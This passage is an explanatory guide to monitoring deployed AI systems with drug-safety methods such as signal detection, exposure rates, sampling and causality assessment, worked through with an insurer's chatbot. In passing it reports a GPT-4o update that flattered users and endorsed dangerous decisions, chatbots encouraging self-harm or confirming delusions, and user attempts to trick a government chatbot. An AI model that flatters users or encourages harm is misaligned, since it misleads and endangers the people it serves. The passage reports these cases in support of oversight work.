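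The algorithm detected eight of the 13 historical problems it was tested on: all five quality defects (including the contaminated heparin of 2008), two of three cases of abuse, and one of five medication errors. It found the quality defects from patients' reactions, without any codes for faulty products. Even in the best setting, only 1.29% of its flags, about 1 in 78, concerned the problem in question.

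A flag for a different problem counted as false even if that problem was real, so the true share of useful flags may be higher. But a flag counted as a success even if it came as much as six months after EMA had logged the problem, when it was no longer needed. With only 13 problems in the test, the 1 in 5 for medication errors could easily have been 2 or 3 in 5.

In everyday work, human review removes most candidate signals. The EudraVigilance database received about 1.77 million reports in 2025, according to the European Medicines Agency's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026). For medicines with an EU-wide authorisation, the agency's staff reviewed 1,201 potential signals in detail, 68% from screening the database and 27% from scientific literature.

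| What happened to the potential signals | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Closed after review | 894 | 74.4% |
| Kept under observation | 99 | 8.2% |
| Still under review | 175 | 14.6% |
| Assessed by the EU's expert committee | 33 | 2.7% |

National authorities contributed another 27, so the committee assessed 60 confirmed signals. Of these, 26 led to a change in the product information and 12 needed only routine monitoring. Most of the rest were still open at the end of the year. The changes included warnings about appendicitis with the schizophrenia drug clozapine and eyelash growth with the cancer drug afatinib.

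Companies that monitored their own products had even fewer successes. In an EU pilot from 2018 to 2025, they searched EudraVigilance for selected substances and sent in 61 standalone signal notifications. Regulators considered 13 valid and confirmed one. This is weak evidence about the companies' ability, since they could also raise concerns in their periodic safety reports. Still, an insurer that starts flagging patterns in complaints should expect most flags to go unconfirmed and give staff time to close them properly.

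### Masking, publicity and misuse

Other reports can hide a real problem in the statistics. Suppose the insurer sends all members a confusing letter about scans, and 2,000 of them complain about approval rules. The comparison group now has 2,400 such complaints among 101,000, and the PRR for the chatbot falls from 4.95 to 0.84, although the chatbot has not changed. Drug safety staff call this masking, and it occurs when one product has so many reports of an event that every other product looks normal. COVID-19 brought so many reports that EMA and national regulators assessed the masking effect under their 2022–2025 work plan.

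The insurer can uncover the problem by removing the complaints about the letter and recalculating. In drug safety, staff also look within subgroups, such as one age group or one region. The European Medicines Agency reports that in large international databases this finds more real reactions and produces fewer false flags. In small databases the benefit may disappear because too few reports remain in each group.

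False increases are probably more common at a deployer. The agency's list of causes includes a rapid rise in use after launch, seasonal use, publicity about an unfounded concern, duplicate reports and company programmes that encourage patients to report. The insurer could see all of them within a year. If a newspaper writes that insurers' chatbots are wrong about scans, members who ignored a bad answer in spring may complain in autumn. Looking at the share of complaints helps if the article makes people complain about the chatbot in general, but it doesn't help much if the article is about scans.

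The methods are also easy to misuse. Some regulators publish their reports, so anyone can calculate thousands of ratios in an afternoon, and journals have printed many of the results. These papers often described their methods too poorly for readers to judge them, so a group of experts published the READUS-PV guideline in 2024. It lists what researchers should disclose, including how they chose the comparison and the thresholds, and is meant to discourage them from presenting a reporting ratio as a risk.

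A careful reader can spot problems even in recent papers. *A systemic pharmacovigilance assessment of ophthalmic atropine*, a study of eye drops, gives the formula for the shrunk ratio of observed to expected reports but calls it the ROR. In the worked example, that formula would give 4.4 instead of 5.0. *Real-world pharmacovigilance of drug-related bone metabolism disorders* labels a combination "high-confidence" if four formulas flag it. All four use the same table of counts, so if reporting behaviour has distorted those counts, they will all give the wrong answer. The paper itself mentions that reporting behaviour can distort the PRR and ROR. A vendor's dashboard that shows a deployer four green or red lights may have the same weakness.

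### A deployer with one system

EudraVigilance covers thousands of substances, so each has a large and varied comparison group. The insurer has one chatbot, and its other channels are a makeshift comparison because different people use them for different questions. A member who gets bad advice by phone may not remember it exactly and may complain about "the insurer", while a chatbot leaves a transcript. Some of the PRR of 4.95 could come from that difference.

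The choice of comparison can change the conclusion even with good data. *Infectious Complications and Toxicities of the Teclistamab Plus Daratumumab Combination* examined whether two drugs for myeloma, a blood cancer, are linked to more reports of pneumonia together than one would predict from each alone. The main estimate was 1.50, with an interval from 1.06 to 2.12. When the comparison used only daratumumab patients whose cancer had returned, the estimate was 1.43 and no longer statistically significant, with an interval from 0.99 to 2.07. Against a background of myeloma reports, it was 3.59. None of these comparisons is clearly the right one, so a reader who saw only one would be overconfident.

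The provider can find patterns more easily because it can compare complaints from many customers, at least if they describe failures in similar terms. A deployer can ask whether others have reported the same failure, and it can also look for patterns in its own reports.

Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, propose a general scheme in which people affected by a particular AI system report bad experiences, an administrator combines the reports over time, and certain results lead to action. They call a deployer that runs such a scheme a "second-party" administrator. A deployer can't repair the model, but it can change how its staff use the system and press the provider for a fix.

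They contrast this scheme with complaints on social media. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, about a week after users began posting examples of it flattering them and endorsing dangerous decisions. Those examples were easy to share, but wrong advice about scan approval would probably never go viral, so a deployer needs another way to notice it. They also accept that reports are one-sided and that people may send far too many or none. They know of no public scheme for AI in mainstream use that has all the parts they describe, so their case rests mainly on examples from other fields.

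**Comparing with the past.** The algorithm that Pinheiro and colleagues built needs only a product's own history. For the insurer, eleven scan complaints in a month would stand out clearly after months with one or two. To compare months, staff need a record of changes to the chatbot and its use, because a new model, a new website menu or the annual change of plans can all affect the number of complaints.

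**Comparing groups of users.** *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether any group makes up a larger share of the reports than of the system's users. Suppose members on a student plan hold 12% of the chatbot's conversations, and the test shows their share of the complaints is at least twice that. They may be getting worse advice or complaining more readily. If students who suffer harm are at most 1.25 times as likely to report it as the average member, their risk of harm is at least 2 / 1.25 = 1.6 times the average. In general, the relative risk is at least β/*b*, where β is the group's over-representation in the reports and *b* is the highest its reporting rate could be as a multiple of the average. Staff can't work out *b* from the complaints alone, so they have to estimate it, for example by phoning a sample of students and other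 members who received wrong answers.

The test is sequential, so staff can check it after every report. With an ordinary test at the 5% level, someone who checks every day will eventually get a false alarm, because each check is another chance for a coincidence. A sequential test sets its threshold so that the total chance of a false alarm stays below a fixed limit however often staff check. The method also divides that limit among the groups, because testing 30 groups creates 30 chances for a false alarm.

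The researchers first tried the test on American reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. Using 29 groups by age and sex, one version of the test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 on 8 May. That is quick, but the researchers already knew which event to look for. In practice, someone would first have had to suspect myocarditis, as several doctors did from their own patients early that year.

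The second trial was harder. It used about 183,000 rejected mortgage applications at three large American lenders and simulated who would complain. The goal was to find groups in which lenders often turned down people with healthy finances. In the simulation where such people were the most likely to complain, the same version of the test, with its threshold set at 1.2 times over-representation, needed 638 reports on average to flag a group. That group's true risk was 1.7 times the average. With the threshold at 1.8 times, the test needed over 16,000 reports. In one setting where people with poor finances complained most, a faster version flagged a group after 271 reports, but that group's risk was only 1.05 times the average.

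If the figures above are right, the insurer would have fewer than 200 chatbot complaints a month, so it could detect large differences between groups but not small ones. It also couldn't use this method to find a fault that affects everyone equally, because no group would be over-represented. Wrong scan advice from an old booklet might be that kind of fault.

*Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines a California hospital system that uses an AI scribe, software that writes up doctors' conversations with patients. Doctors could comment on each note. Across 50,123 consultations, 470 doctors used the scribe, but only 55 of them left comments, for a total of 467. The researchers used standard software to group the comments by similarity, removed groups unrelated to safety, such as requests for bullet points, and grouped the remaining 390 comments again.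 The largest group, with 72 comments, concerned wrong drug names, doses and instructions.

The second largest group, with 67 comments, was about sleep medicine. Most of these seem to come from one sleep specialist who commented a lot, so they don't show that the scribe is worse at sleep medicine than at anything else. The most active doctor in the study submitted 151 comments, nearly a third of the total. The researchers treat their findings as signals that problems exist and make no claim about how common they are. The data don't include errors that doctors corrected without commenting.

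This is probably the best method for the insurer to start with. It works with a few hundred comments and can find a problem that has no code yet, but it requires someone to read the groups. In the first round, the software set aside 148 comments as noise, though some clearly described safety problems.

### Building comparisons and reading flags

The most important skill in building a comparison is asking what else differs between the two sides. Staff have to decide which complaints belong to the chatbot, which channels to compare it with, what period to cover, and whether to separate complaints from before and after a model change. They should write these decisions down before they see the result, because anyone who tries six comparisons will probably find one that produces a flag. They also need to know when to merge categories. The European Medicines Agency treats two medical terms as synonyms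 if someone reporting on a single patient couldn't reliably choose between them. By that test, "wrong approval rule" and "outdated information" belong together, since an agent with one complaint can't tell which it is.

Interpreting small numbers takes some arithmetic, most of which staff can learn in an afternoon. Suppose the insurer sorts complaints into 30 categories, each with an average of 1.5 a month. If complaints arrive independently, the chance that a given category reaches four or more in a month is about 6.6%, so about two of the 30 will reach that level by chance in an ordinary month. The chance of eleven or more in a given category is below one in a million. Real complaints vary more than this calculation allows, since one angry online forum can produce several at once, so it is sensible to be somewhat more sceptical of a four or a five than the percentages suggest. Staff should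 also count the people behind the reports, because eleven complaints from eleven members are much stronger evidence than eleven from one clinic.

The last step needs someone who knows the subject, and statistical skill is of little use in it. In drug safety this person is usually a doctor or pharmacist, who can recognise when a reaction is a symptom of the illness or is already on the label. At the insurer it would be an experienced claims specialist.

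Suppose she reads the eleven scan complaints. One member and her clinic both complained about the same case, so those two count as one. In another, the scan took place abroad, where different rules apply, and the chatbot was right. The remaining nine members are all on plans whose approval rules changed on 1 January, and in every transcript the chatbot quoted the previous year's rule. She now has fewer cases but a much stronger and more specific suspicion, and she can tell the technical staff which conversations to replay.

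## Exposure: counting harms against use

The claims specialist's nine cases would be alarming if 100 members had asked the chatbot about scans that month, and less so if 20,000 had. To judge how alarming the cases are, staff need to know the exposure, meaning the amount of use with which they compare the number of harms.

### Why a count is not a rate

The number of reports is roughly the product of three quantities:

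reports = uses × harms per use × share of harms that people report

Suppose complaints about scans double from 10 to 20 in a month. Twice as many members may have asked about scans, the chatbot may have been wrong twice as often, or a newspaper article may have made members twice as willing to complain. The count would be 20 in each case, but the chatbot would need repair only if it had been wrong more often.

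The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warns users of its reporting database that reports cannot establish how often an event occurs. Collecting more reports wouldn't solve the problem, because nobody files one for a patient who took the drug without trouble. The database already has about 24 million reports going back to 1969, according to an FDA presentation.

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, tried to separate harm from exposure for American chatbot conversations about suicide or self-harm. They estimated that the chatbot encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in 2.4 million conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025, while all conversations on the subject rose from about 4 million to 12 million. The number of conversations with these failures rose by two thirds, but their share of the total fell from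 60% to about 33%.

These estimates are rough because Mengesha and colleagues had detailed figures only from OpenAI and applied them to every chatbot. In their own simulation of the uncertainty, the combination of more use and lower risk per conversation appeared only 59% of the time. A deployer still needs both the rate, to judge its safeguards, and the total, to know how many people may need help.

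### How drug safety estimates exposure

The crudest estimate of exposure to a drug comes from sales. If a company sells 73 million tablets in a year and the usual dose is two a day, that is about 100,000 patient-years of use, where a patient-year is one person treated for one year. Fifty reports of liver injury would then give a reporting rate of 50 per 100,000 patient-years. The true rate is higher because not all cases are reported.

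Sales figures don't show who took the tablets, or whether anyone did. Prescription records are more informative because they can show the patient's age and illness, though some patients never collect or finish the medicine. Patient-years also hide differences in how long people were treated. Treating 1,000 people for ten years and treating 10,000 people for one year both give 10,000 patient-years, but only the first group could reveal a harm that takes five years to develop.

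Insurance claims and health records are better because they can connect a person's prescription to their later diagnoses, so researchers can count the patients who took the drug and stayed well. The FDA's Sentinel System, which Congress required in a 2007 law, does this on a national scale. Insurers and other organisations keep their own data. The FDA sends each one a query, and staff there run it and return results without direct identifiers.

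By April 2024 Sentinel covered over 1.3 billion person-years, according to the Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System* (2025). A later presentation, the Sentinel System's *Active Surveillance of Medical Product Use in the FDA’s Sentinel*, reports over 540 million patient IDs as of October 2025, about 139 million of which were still receiving new data. One person can have several IDs, for example after changing insurers.

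Sentinel's advantage over a reporting system is clearest when it is used to follow up a report. FDA staff found a published case of an infant who developed dangerously low blood sugar while taking nadolol, a beta-blocker, for a benign growth of blood vessels. They used Sentinel to find out how many children took beta-blockers, why they took them, and how often low blood sugar followed. Together with other evidence, the results led the FDA to approve new warnings for beta-blockers.

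Sentinel's claims data lack clinical detail, and a new drug may have too few users to study. The FDA planned Sentinel studies for 12 drugs at approval, but for seven of them it was still tracking whether enough patients took the drug. The FDA has also begun to screen Sentinel's data for unsuspected harms. Two of these analyses produced statistically significant alerts, and the agency closed both after a preliminary look.

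### Reporting delay and the six phases

AI has no equivalent of Sentinel, so analysts often have to work with news reports. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works, using 75 autonomous vehicle incidents from July 2014 to February 2025. The incidents came from the AI Incident Database, a public collection based on media reports. On average, a report came 170 days after the event. The delay curve they fitted has a median of only about 17 days, so a small number of very late reports must account for much of that average.

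An approach borrowed from epidemiology sorts a problem into phases when exact rates are out of reach. At first there is no evidence that a type of incident has occurred. It then occurs rarely, and may expand rapidly before anyone has effective controls. Afterwards it may settle at a high level (endemic and unmitigated), settle at a lower level because controls partly work (endemic and mitigated), or become rare again (rare and mitigated). It can also return to an earlier phase if a control fails. Each phase has a different response, from watching to audits and mandatory reporting.

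Companies that test autonomous vehicles in California must report every collision within ten days and their total autonomous mileage every year, so Abraham and colleagues could apply the same phase rules to the news-based incidents and to the mandatory collision reports. The two agreed in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.062. A model given only news reports could not identify the phase.

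The number of incidents was flat from December 2020 to November 2024, while incidents per million miles appeared to fall. The fall was not statistically significant (p = 0.27), so the data are also compatible with a constant rate. Abraham and colleagues conclude that growing use explains the incidents better than growing danger.

Their remedy is a panel of experts who interpret the statistics with knowledge of how companies use the technology. To illustrate it, they read the incident reports and picked out turning points such as the arrival of Cruise's robotaxis in 2022 and their withdrawal in October 2023. The method is plausible, but this barely tests it, because they already knew the history and convened no independent panel. They also assumed that companies rarely make their cars less safe, which is part of what a safety monitor needs to find out.

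The insurer can apply both ideas on a small scale. Its expert panel might be a claims specialist and the person who runs the chatbot, who together know that the plans changed in January and the website menu in March. To account for delay, the insurer can use past records to estimate how many complaints are still to come, which epidemiologists call nowcasting. If 30% of complaints about a month's conversations normally arrive by the end of that month, six complaints suggest an eventual 20, though with so few complaints the plausible range runs from about 7 to 44. Without this correction, the latest month will nearly always look better than the ones before it.

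### What a deployer can count

A drug regulator has to infer use from tablets sold or claims paid, but the insurer can log every conversation and count, for example, how many members asked about scans on a given day.

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, lists logging across distributed infrastructure among the difficulties of monitoring. The insurer's website, its document search and the supplier's model may each keep separate records, and staff can join the records of a conversation only if they all carry the same conversation number.

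Staff also have to choose what to divide by. Mengesha and colleagues recommend a fixed form of question that asks how many harmful events happen in a given period, among which people or conversations, and after exposure to what. The insurer might ask how many conversations about scan approval each month include a wrong rule from the chatbot. Suppose 20,000 of the million monthly conversations concern scan approval and 100 of those contain a wrong rule. The rate is 1 in 10,000 of all conversations but 1 in 200 of those about scans. The second rate is more useful because a member who asks about dental cover was never at risk of this error.

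### Reading a sample

Staff can't read a million conversations a month, so they read a random sample. Suppose they read 3,000 and find no harm. As in a clinical trial with no cases of a side effect, the chance of finding none is (1 − *p*)^3000 if the true rate is *p*. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/3,000, or 1 in 1,000, which is the 95% upper limit for the rate. In general, the 95% upper limit after *n* cases without an event is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

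For the insurer, a rate of 1 in 1,000 means 1,000 harms a month. If the reviewers find one harmful conversation instead of none, the upper limit rises to about 1,600 a month. To lower the limit to a rate of 1 in 10,000, they would have to read 30,000 conversations without finding any harm, which takes 1,500 hours at three minutes each. The rule also assumes reviewers recognise every harm they read. If they miss one in five, finding no harm in 3,000 conversations gives an upper limit of about 1,250 harms a month.

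The same caution applies to good news from real systems. In *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), Britain's Government Digital Service reports that users of its chatbot for government guidance tried 508 times to trick it into giving harmful or inappropriate answers, and that the safeguards stopped every attempt. By the rule of three, up to about 1 in 170 similar attempts could still succeed. A new kind of attack might succeed more often, and staff can't count attempts they fail to recognise.

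A random sample of 3,000 would include only about 60 conversations on scan approval. If staff already suspect the scans, they can draw 1,500 conversations from the 20,000 about scans and 1,500 from the other 980,000. Suppose they find 15 wrong rules in the first batch and no harm in the second. The estimated rate for scan conversations is 1%, or about 200 wrong rules a month. For the other conversations, the upper limit is 1 in 500, so there could still be as many as 1,960 harms a month. Staff need to calculate the two rates separately, because dividing 15 by 3,000 and multiplying by a million would give 5,000 wrong rules a month instead of 200.

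### Automated filters and false alarms

Software can read every conversation, so deployers often want a filter that flags suspicious ones for a person to check. Sensitivity here is the share of harmful conversations the filter flags, and specificity is the share of harmless ones it leaves alone. Suppose harm occurs in 1 of 10,000 conversations, and the insurer buys a filter with 80% sensitivity and 99% specificity. In a month with a million conversations, the filter flags 80 of the 100 harmful ones and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Under 1% of the flagged conversations are harmful, and checking them all at three minutes each takes about 500 hours.

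| Setting | Real flags | False flags | Share real | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations, 99% specificity | 80 | 9,999 | 0.8% | 504 hours |
| All conversations, 99.9% specificity | 80 | 1,000 | 7.4% | 54 hours |
| Only the 20,000 about scans, 99% specificity | 80 | 199 | 29% | 14 hours |

The last row assumes that all 100 harms concern scans. The filter is no better than in the first row, but harm is 50 times as common in the conversations it screens. Narrowing the traffic is often easier than improving the software, though the filter then misses harms on other subjects. The second row is optimistic, because a stricter setting usually lowers sensitivity too.

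Even with only the first filter, reviewers find one harm in every 126 flagged conversations, compared with one in 10,000 if they read at random.

The number of flags, however, is a poor basis for estimating the rate of harm. In the first row, the filter flags 1.0079% of conversations. If staff subtract the 1% they expect to be false alarms and adjust for missed cases, they get the correct figure of 100 harms. But if the specificity is really 99.1% instead of 99%, the same number of flags means about 1,360 harms. Measuring specificity to within a tenth of a percentage point would require labeling roughly 38,000 harmless conversations by hand. Checking a random sample of the flags and counting how many are real takes much less work.

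The choice of detection method affects the measured rate even for more common problems. In *ShareChat* (2025), a dataset of real conversations with five chatbots, 3.0% of conversations contained a toxic chatbot reply according to one method and 5.8% according to another.

### Published rates

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives some of the best-known figures: about 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Staff wrote detailed guides to what such conversations look like, checked the guides with clinicians and used them to measure real traffic. The company warns that small differences in measurement can change these numbers a lot, and that a useful filter for rare events will produce false positives.

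These are rates of distress among users, so they measure exposure, not harm done by the chatbot. For harm, OpenAI mainly reports relative figures, such as a 65% fall in responses about suicide and self-harm that don't fully meet its standards. Clinicians who rated responses agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time, which limits the precision of any rate of bad answers.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, came closer to a rate of harm. They analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated the rest on four levels, from none to severe, for their potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions. About 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort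 beliefs, for instance by confirming a delusion.

Sharma and colleagues checked both steps against human judgement. The first model kept almost 90% of the relevant conversations. Over 95% of the second model's ratings were within one level of the human rating. This test is lenient because it counts a "moderate" conversation rated "severe" as a success, so readers could overestimate the accuracy of ratings near the top of the scale.

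The study found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, which should worry any deployer that relies on feedback buttons.

Deployers can also publish figures. GOV.UK Chat runs on a Claude model, and the Government Digital Service reports that its accuracy rose from 76% in the first benchmark to 90%. Subject experts and automated tools assess the answers, and count one as accurate only if it meets all the standards of published government content. In a pilot with 23,838 questions, staff scored 1,084 question-and-answer pairs by hand. Many of the inaccurate 10% of answers were only incomplete, so that figure isn't a rate of harm. A modest random sample is enough for a fault this common, but rare faults call for filters. The service uses both, according to *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). Experts study the logs, and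 live monitoring flags possible problems for a person to review.

### What privacy and logs leave out

Privacy rules restrict what analysts can see. Sharma and colleagues could rate only single conversations, so they may have missed harm that built up over weeks. In the pilot described in Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), outside researchers received only summaries of groups of similar conversations, and the software dropped any group below a minimum size. That protects users, but it can also hide harms that happened to only a few people. The pilot also left out conversations from business customers, so an insurer can't assume that a provider's published rates apply to its own chatbot.

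At the insurer, every false flag means an employee reads a member's health questions for no benefit. This happens 9,999 times a month in the first row of the table, which is a reason to narrow the filter even if reviewers have time to spare. When the insurer deletes old conversations, it can keep the monthly counts by topic and chatbot version, which it will need when a late complaint arrives.

Some harms never appear in the logs. In 0.048% of conversations, Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had acted on distorted beliefs. They consider this a lower bound because people who regret following advice may never return to say so.

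Unlike most deployers, the insurer holds claims data, the kind of data Sentinel analyzes. Suppose 20,000 members asked the chatbot about scan approval, and the insurer later refused claims from 600 of them because nobody had requested approval. Of 10,000 members who phoned instead, it refused claims from 150 for the same reason. The refusal rates are 3% and 1.5%, and they include members who never complained. People who phone may be more careful than people who use a chatbot, so the difference alone doesn't prove that the chatbot caused the refusals. The insurer would also need a lawful basis for linking conversations to claims.

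### The skills that counting requires

To design a sample, staff have to define which conversations belong to the population, draw from them at random and record how many came from each group, so that colleagues can weight the results later. Choosing "a few from each day" by hand tends to favour short or interesting conversations.

Understanding base rates helps staff most before the insurer buys a filter. A vendor may advertise 99% accuracy, but if harm occurs in 1 of 10,000 conversations, a program that never flags anything is 99.99% accurate. Staff should ask for sensitivity and specificity separately, ask which conversations the vendor tested the filter on, and calculate how many flags to expect from their own traffic. In *Wink* (2026), a paper on coding agents (AI systems that write and edit software), researchers required at least 80% of each filter's flags to be correct before they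 ran it on 10% of daily traffic. The insurer should also set such a target and measure it on ordinary traffic, because a test set packed with failures makes a filter look more precise than it will be in use.

Staff need conversations that people have already labelled to validate a filter. For an earlier study, Anthropic tested its definitions and method on a public set of conversations, labelling some by hand, before analysing its own users' data. The insurer can start with its case reports. If the filter catches 40 of 50 known harmful conversations, its sensitivity is probably between 67% and 89%, at least for the kind of harm that people report. The wording of the instructions also matters. Anthropic warns that a model required to name a problem in every conversation will find one, so the form needs a "nothing notable" option. Staff should repeat the validation after each change to the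 chatbot, because drift can invalidate earlier results.

One full-time reviewer with 160 hours a month can read about 3,200 conversations at three minutes each, so the insurer has to decide which conversations to leave unread. A reasonable split might be 1,500 drawn at random from all traffic, 800 from topics with known problems, 300 flagged by a narrow filter, and 600 second readings by a colleague to check whether the two agree. Reading hundreds of harmless flags in a row dulls attention, so a supervisor can slip a few known harmful conversations into the pile each week. If the reviewer misses them, that week's clean results deserve little trust.

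## Causality: did the system cause the harm?

The claims specialist has nine transcripts in which the chatbot quoted last year's approval rule. She suspects the old booklet is the source, but nobody has tested that, and a wrong answer in a transcript doesn't prove that the answer led to the bill. Drug safety staff handle this kind of doubt with causality assessment, a structured judgement of how likely the product is to have caused the harm in a given case.

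Drug safety reviewers try to separate whether a drug can cause a certain harm from whether it did so in a particular patient. Trials and large databases help answer the first question, which is about people in general. The second depends on the details of the patient's case.

For the diabetes and weight-loss drug semaglutide, trial data and a case report point to different answers. In an analysis of five trials, 2.8% of patients on the drug had depressive symptoms that needed clinical evaluation, compared with 4.1% on placebo. *Oral semaglutide-associated depression in a patient with type 2 diabetes mellitus* (Alanazi and Alanazi, 2026) cites this result but also describes a 54-year-old man with no psychiatric history who developed moderately severe depression two weeks after his dose went up. The trials suggest that semaglutide doesn't often cause depression, but the average could hide a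 few susceptible patients. His case can't settle whether the drug causes depression in general either, because some people in any large group become depressed in any two-week period.

### Judging a single case

Assessors first check whether the harm followed the drug after an interval that fits the way the drug works. They then consider other causes, such as another illness or another drug. Dechallenge means stopping the drug to see whether the harm ends. Recovery is weak evidence if the harm would have passed anyway or if doctors began another treatment on the same day. Rechallenge means giving the drug again to see whether the harm returns. A clear relapse is hard to attribute to anything else, but it puts the patient through the harm a second time.

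Rechallenge is therefore rare. *Large Language Models for World Health Organization–Uppsala Monitoring Centre Drug–Adverse Event Causality* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found a positive rechallenge in only 0.4% of the nearly 1.5 million reports in the FDA's 2024 data.

The WHO-UMC system, one of the most widely used methods, sorts cases into six categories.

| Category | Timing | Other explanations | Stopping and giving again |
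|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | Plausible | Cannot explain the event | Plausible response to stopping; satisfactory rechallenge if necessary |
| Probable | Reasonable | Unlikely | Reasonable response to stopping; no rechallenge needed |
| Possible | Reasonable | Could also explain the event | Information may be missing or unclear |
| Unlikely | Makes a link improbable | Plausible | No requirement |
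| Conditional | More data needed, or under examination | | |
| Unassessable | Information insufficient or contradictory, and nobody can add to it | | |

To be rated "certain", the event must also be a specific, objective disorder or a recognised effect of the drug, such as a severe allergic reaction immediately after an injection of a drug the patient has had before. A vaguer complaint can't qualify even if it returns when the patient is given the drug again. Most cases end up as "possible" or "probable", so the guide advises assessors to start with one of those two, check whether the criteria fit, and move up or down a step if they don't.

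The Naranjo questionnaire replaces this overall judgement with ten questions and a score. According to LiverTox, an online reference on drug-induced liver injury from the US National Institutes of Health, an answer of "do not know" always scores 0, and a total of 9 or more means "definite", 5 to 8 "probable", 1 to 4 "possible" and 0 or less "doubtful". Alanazi and Alanazi scored their patient as follows.

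| Question | Yes / no | Score | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier conclusive reports? | +1 / 0 | 0 | Two earlier patients, both on the injected form |
| Event after the drug? | +2 / −1 | +2 | Two weeks after the dose increase |
| Better after stopping? | +1 / 0 | +1 | Recovered within four weeks of the final stop |
| Back when given again? | +2 / −1 | +2 | Relapsed during the second course |
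| Other possible causes? | −1 / +2 | 0 | Examined but not fully excluded |
| Back on placebo? | −1 / +1 | 0 | Not tried |
| Toxic level in the blood? | +1 / 0 | 0 | No such finding |
| Worse at a higher dose? | +1 / 0 | +1 | Well on 3 mg, depressed on 7 mg |
| Similar reaction in the past? | +1 / 0 | 0 | None |
| Objective evidence? | +1 / 0 | +1 | Standard depression scales |
| Total | | 7 | Probable |

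The score is less certain than it looks. Semaglutide has a half-life of about a week, so about a quarter of the drug was still in his body when the second course began two weeks after he had stopped. His depression score had also begun to rise the week before the dose went back up to 7 mg. Alanazi and Alanazi accept that the rechallenge supports a link but doesn't confirm it. A stricter assessor could call the rechallenge ambiguous, which scores 0, and judge that other causes were possible, which scores −1. The total would then be 4, or "possible". An assessor who thought the doctors had excluded every other cause would give +2 on that question and reach 9, or "definite".

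The category often depends on whether other causes can be ruled out. In *Acute biliary pancreatitis after semaglutide dose escalation in an adolescent with obesity*, the patient had gallstones, which can cause pancreatitis by themselves. The case scored 3, "possible". If the doctors had been able to rule out every other cause, and the other answers had stayed the same, the score would have been 6, "probable".

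### How far trained assessors agree

Experts who rely on their own overall judgement agree poorly. When five senior experts independently judged 150 drug-event pairs, their agreement was not far above chance (kappa 0.20). They agreed more on cases they considered likely, certain or excluded (0.30 to 0.40) than on "doubtful" ones (0.03).

Naranjo, Busto and colleagues (1981), in *A Method for Estimating the Probability of Adverse Drug Reactions*, designed a questionnaire to reduce disagreement about whether a drug caused a reaction. Two physicians and four pharmacists judged 63 suspected reactions using the ordinary definitions, then again six weeks later using the questionnaire. Agreement between raters, measured by kappa, rose from 0.21–0.40 to 0.69–0.86.

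Other researchers have had less success with the Naranjo questionnaire. LiverTox cites a Spanish study of 225 suspected liver injuries in which two reviewers using the questionnaire agreed in only 45% of cases, with a kappa of 0.17. With RUCAM, a scale designed for liver injury, they agreed in 72%, with a kappa of 0.71. The Naranjo questionnaire leaves out much of what matters for the liver, such as which diagnoses to exclude, and includes a question about drug levels in the blood, which seldom help. A deployer that used the questionnaire unchanged for its chatbot would probably have the same trouble.

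A more structured method doesn't always make raters agree more. *Interrater agreement of two adverse drug reaction causality assessment methods* (Mouton, Mehta and colleagues, 2017) compared the WHO-UMC categories with the Liverpool tool, a flowchart adapted from the Naranjo questions. Four experienced raters assessed 48 drug-event pairs from South African hospitals, with two raters per method on each pair. They agreed exactly on 34 pairs with the WHO-UMC system (kappa 0.61) and on 22 with the flowchart (kappa 0.27). The raters didn't know how to proceed in the flowchart when a patient had died or when there were two suspect drugs. With both methods, one rater leaned towards "probable", another towards "possible" and a third towards "unlikely".

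Discussing the criteria seems to help assessors agree at least as much as the form does. Ha and colleagues asked three experts to apply the WHO-UMC system to a few pilot cases, and the experts' agreement fell short of the target kappa of 0.50. After they discussed their disagreements and settled how to read the criteria, they reached 0.64 on new cases. They reached 0.76 in the main set of 337 assessments.

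These figures all measure agreement between assessors, who can agree and still be wrong. The WHO-UMC guide says that no method has produced a precise and reliable estimate of how likely it is that a drug caused an event, and that causality assessment can't "change uncertainty into certainty". Cases with several plausible causes are harder to assess. *Causality assessment of adverse drug reactions* (2005) compared published algorithms with an expert panel, found an average kappa of 0.26, and identified competing causes as a weak point of the algorithms.

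### Replay and ablation

The insurer's log shows that the chatbot made the error, but staff still have to find out why and whether the error led to the harm.

To find out why an error occurred, Balendran and colleagues propose starting with reproducibility tests. Staff run the system again to find the exact conditions under which the error occurs, then vary those conditions to look for similar errors. Next, they run ablation studies, removing or swapping one component at a time to see which one produced the error. In a hospital, possible causes include the scanner, the software that prepares the images, biases in the training data and the way a person read the result. Balendran and colleagues warn that a hospital that skips this work may switch off a system it could have corrected.

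Replay is the easiest of these tests to run. Staff give the chatbot the recorded conversation, documents and settings and see whether it fails again. This serves the same purpose as a rechallenge but doesn't expose a member to risk, so staff can repeat it as often as they like.

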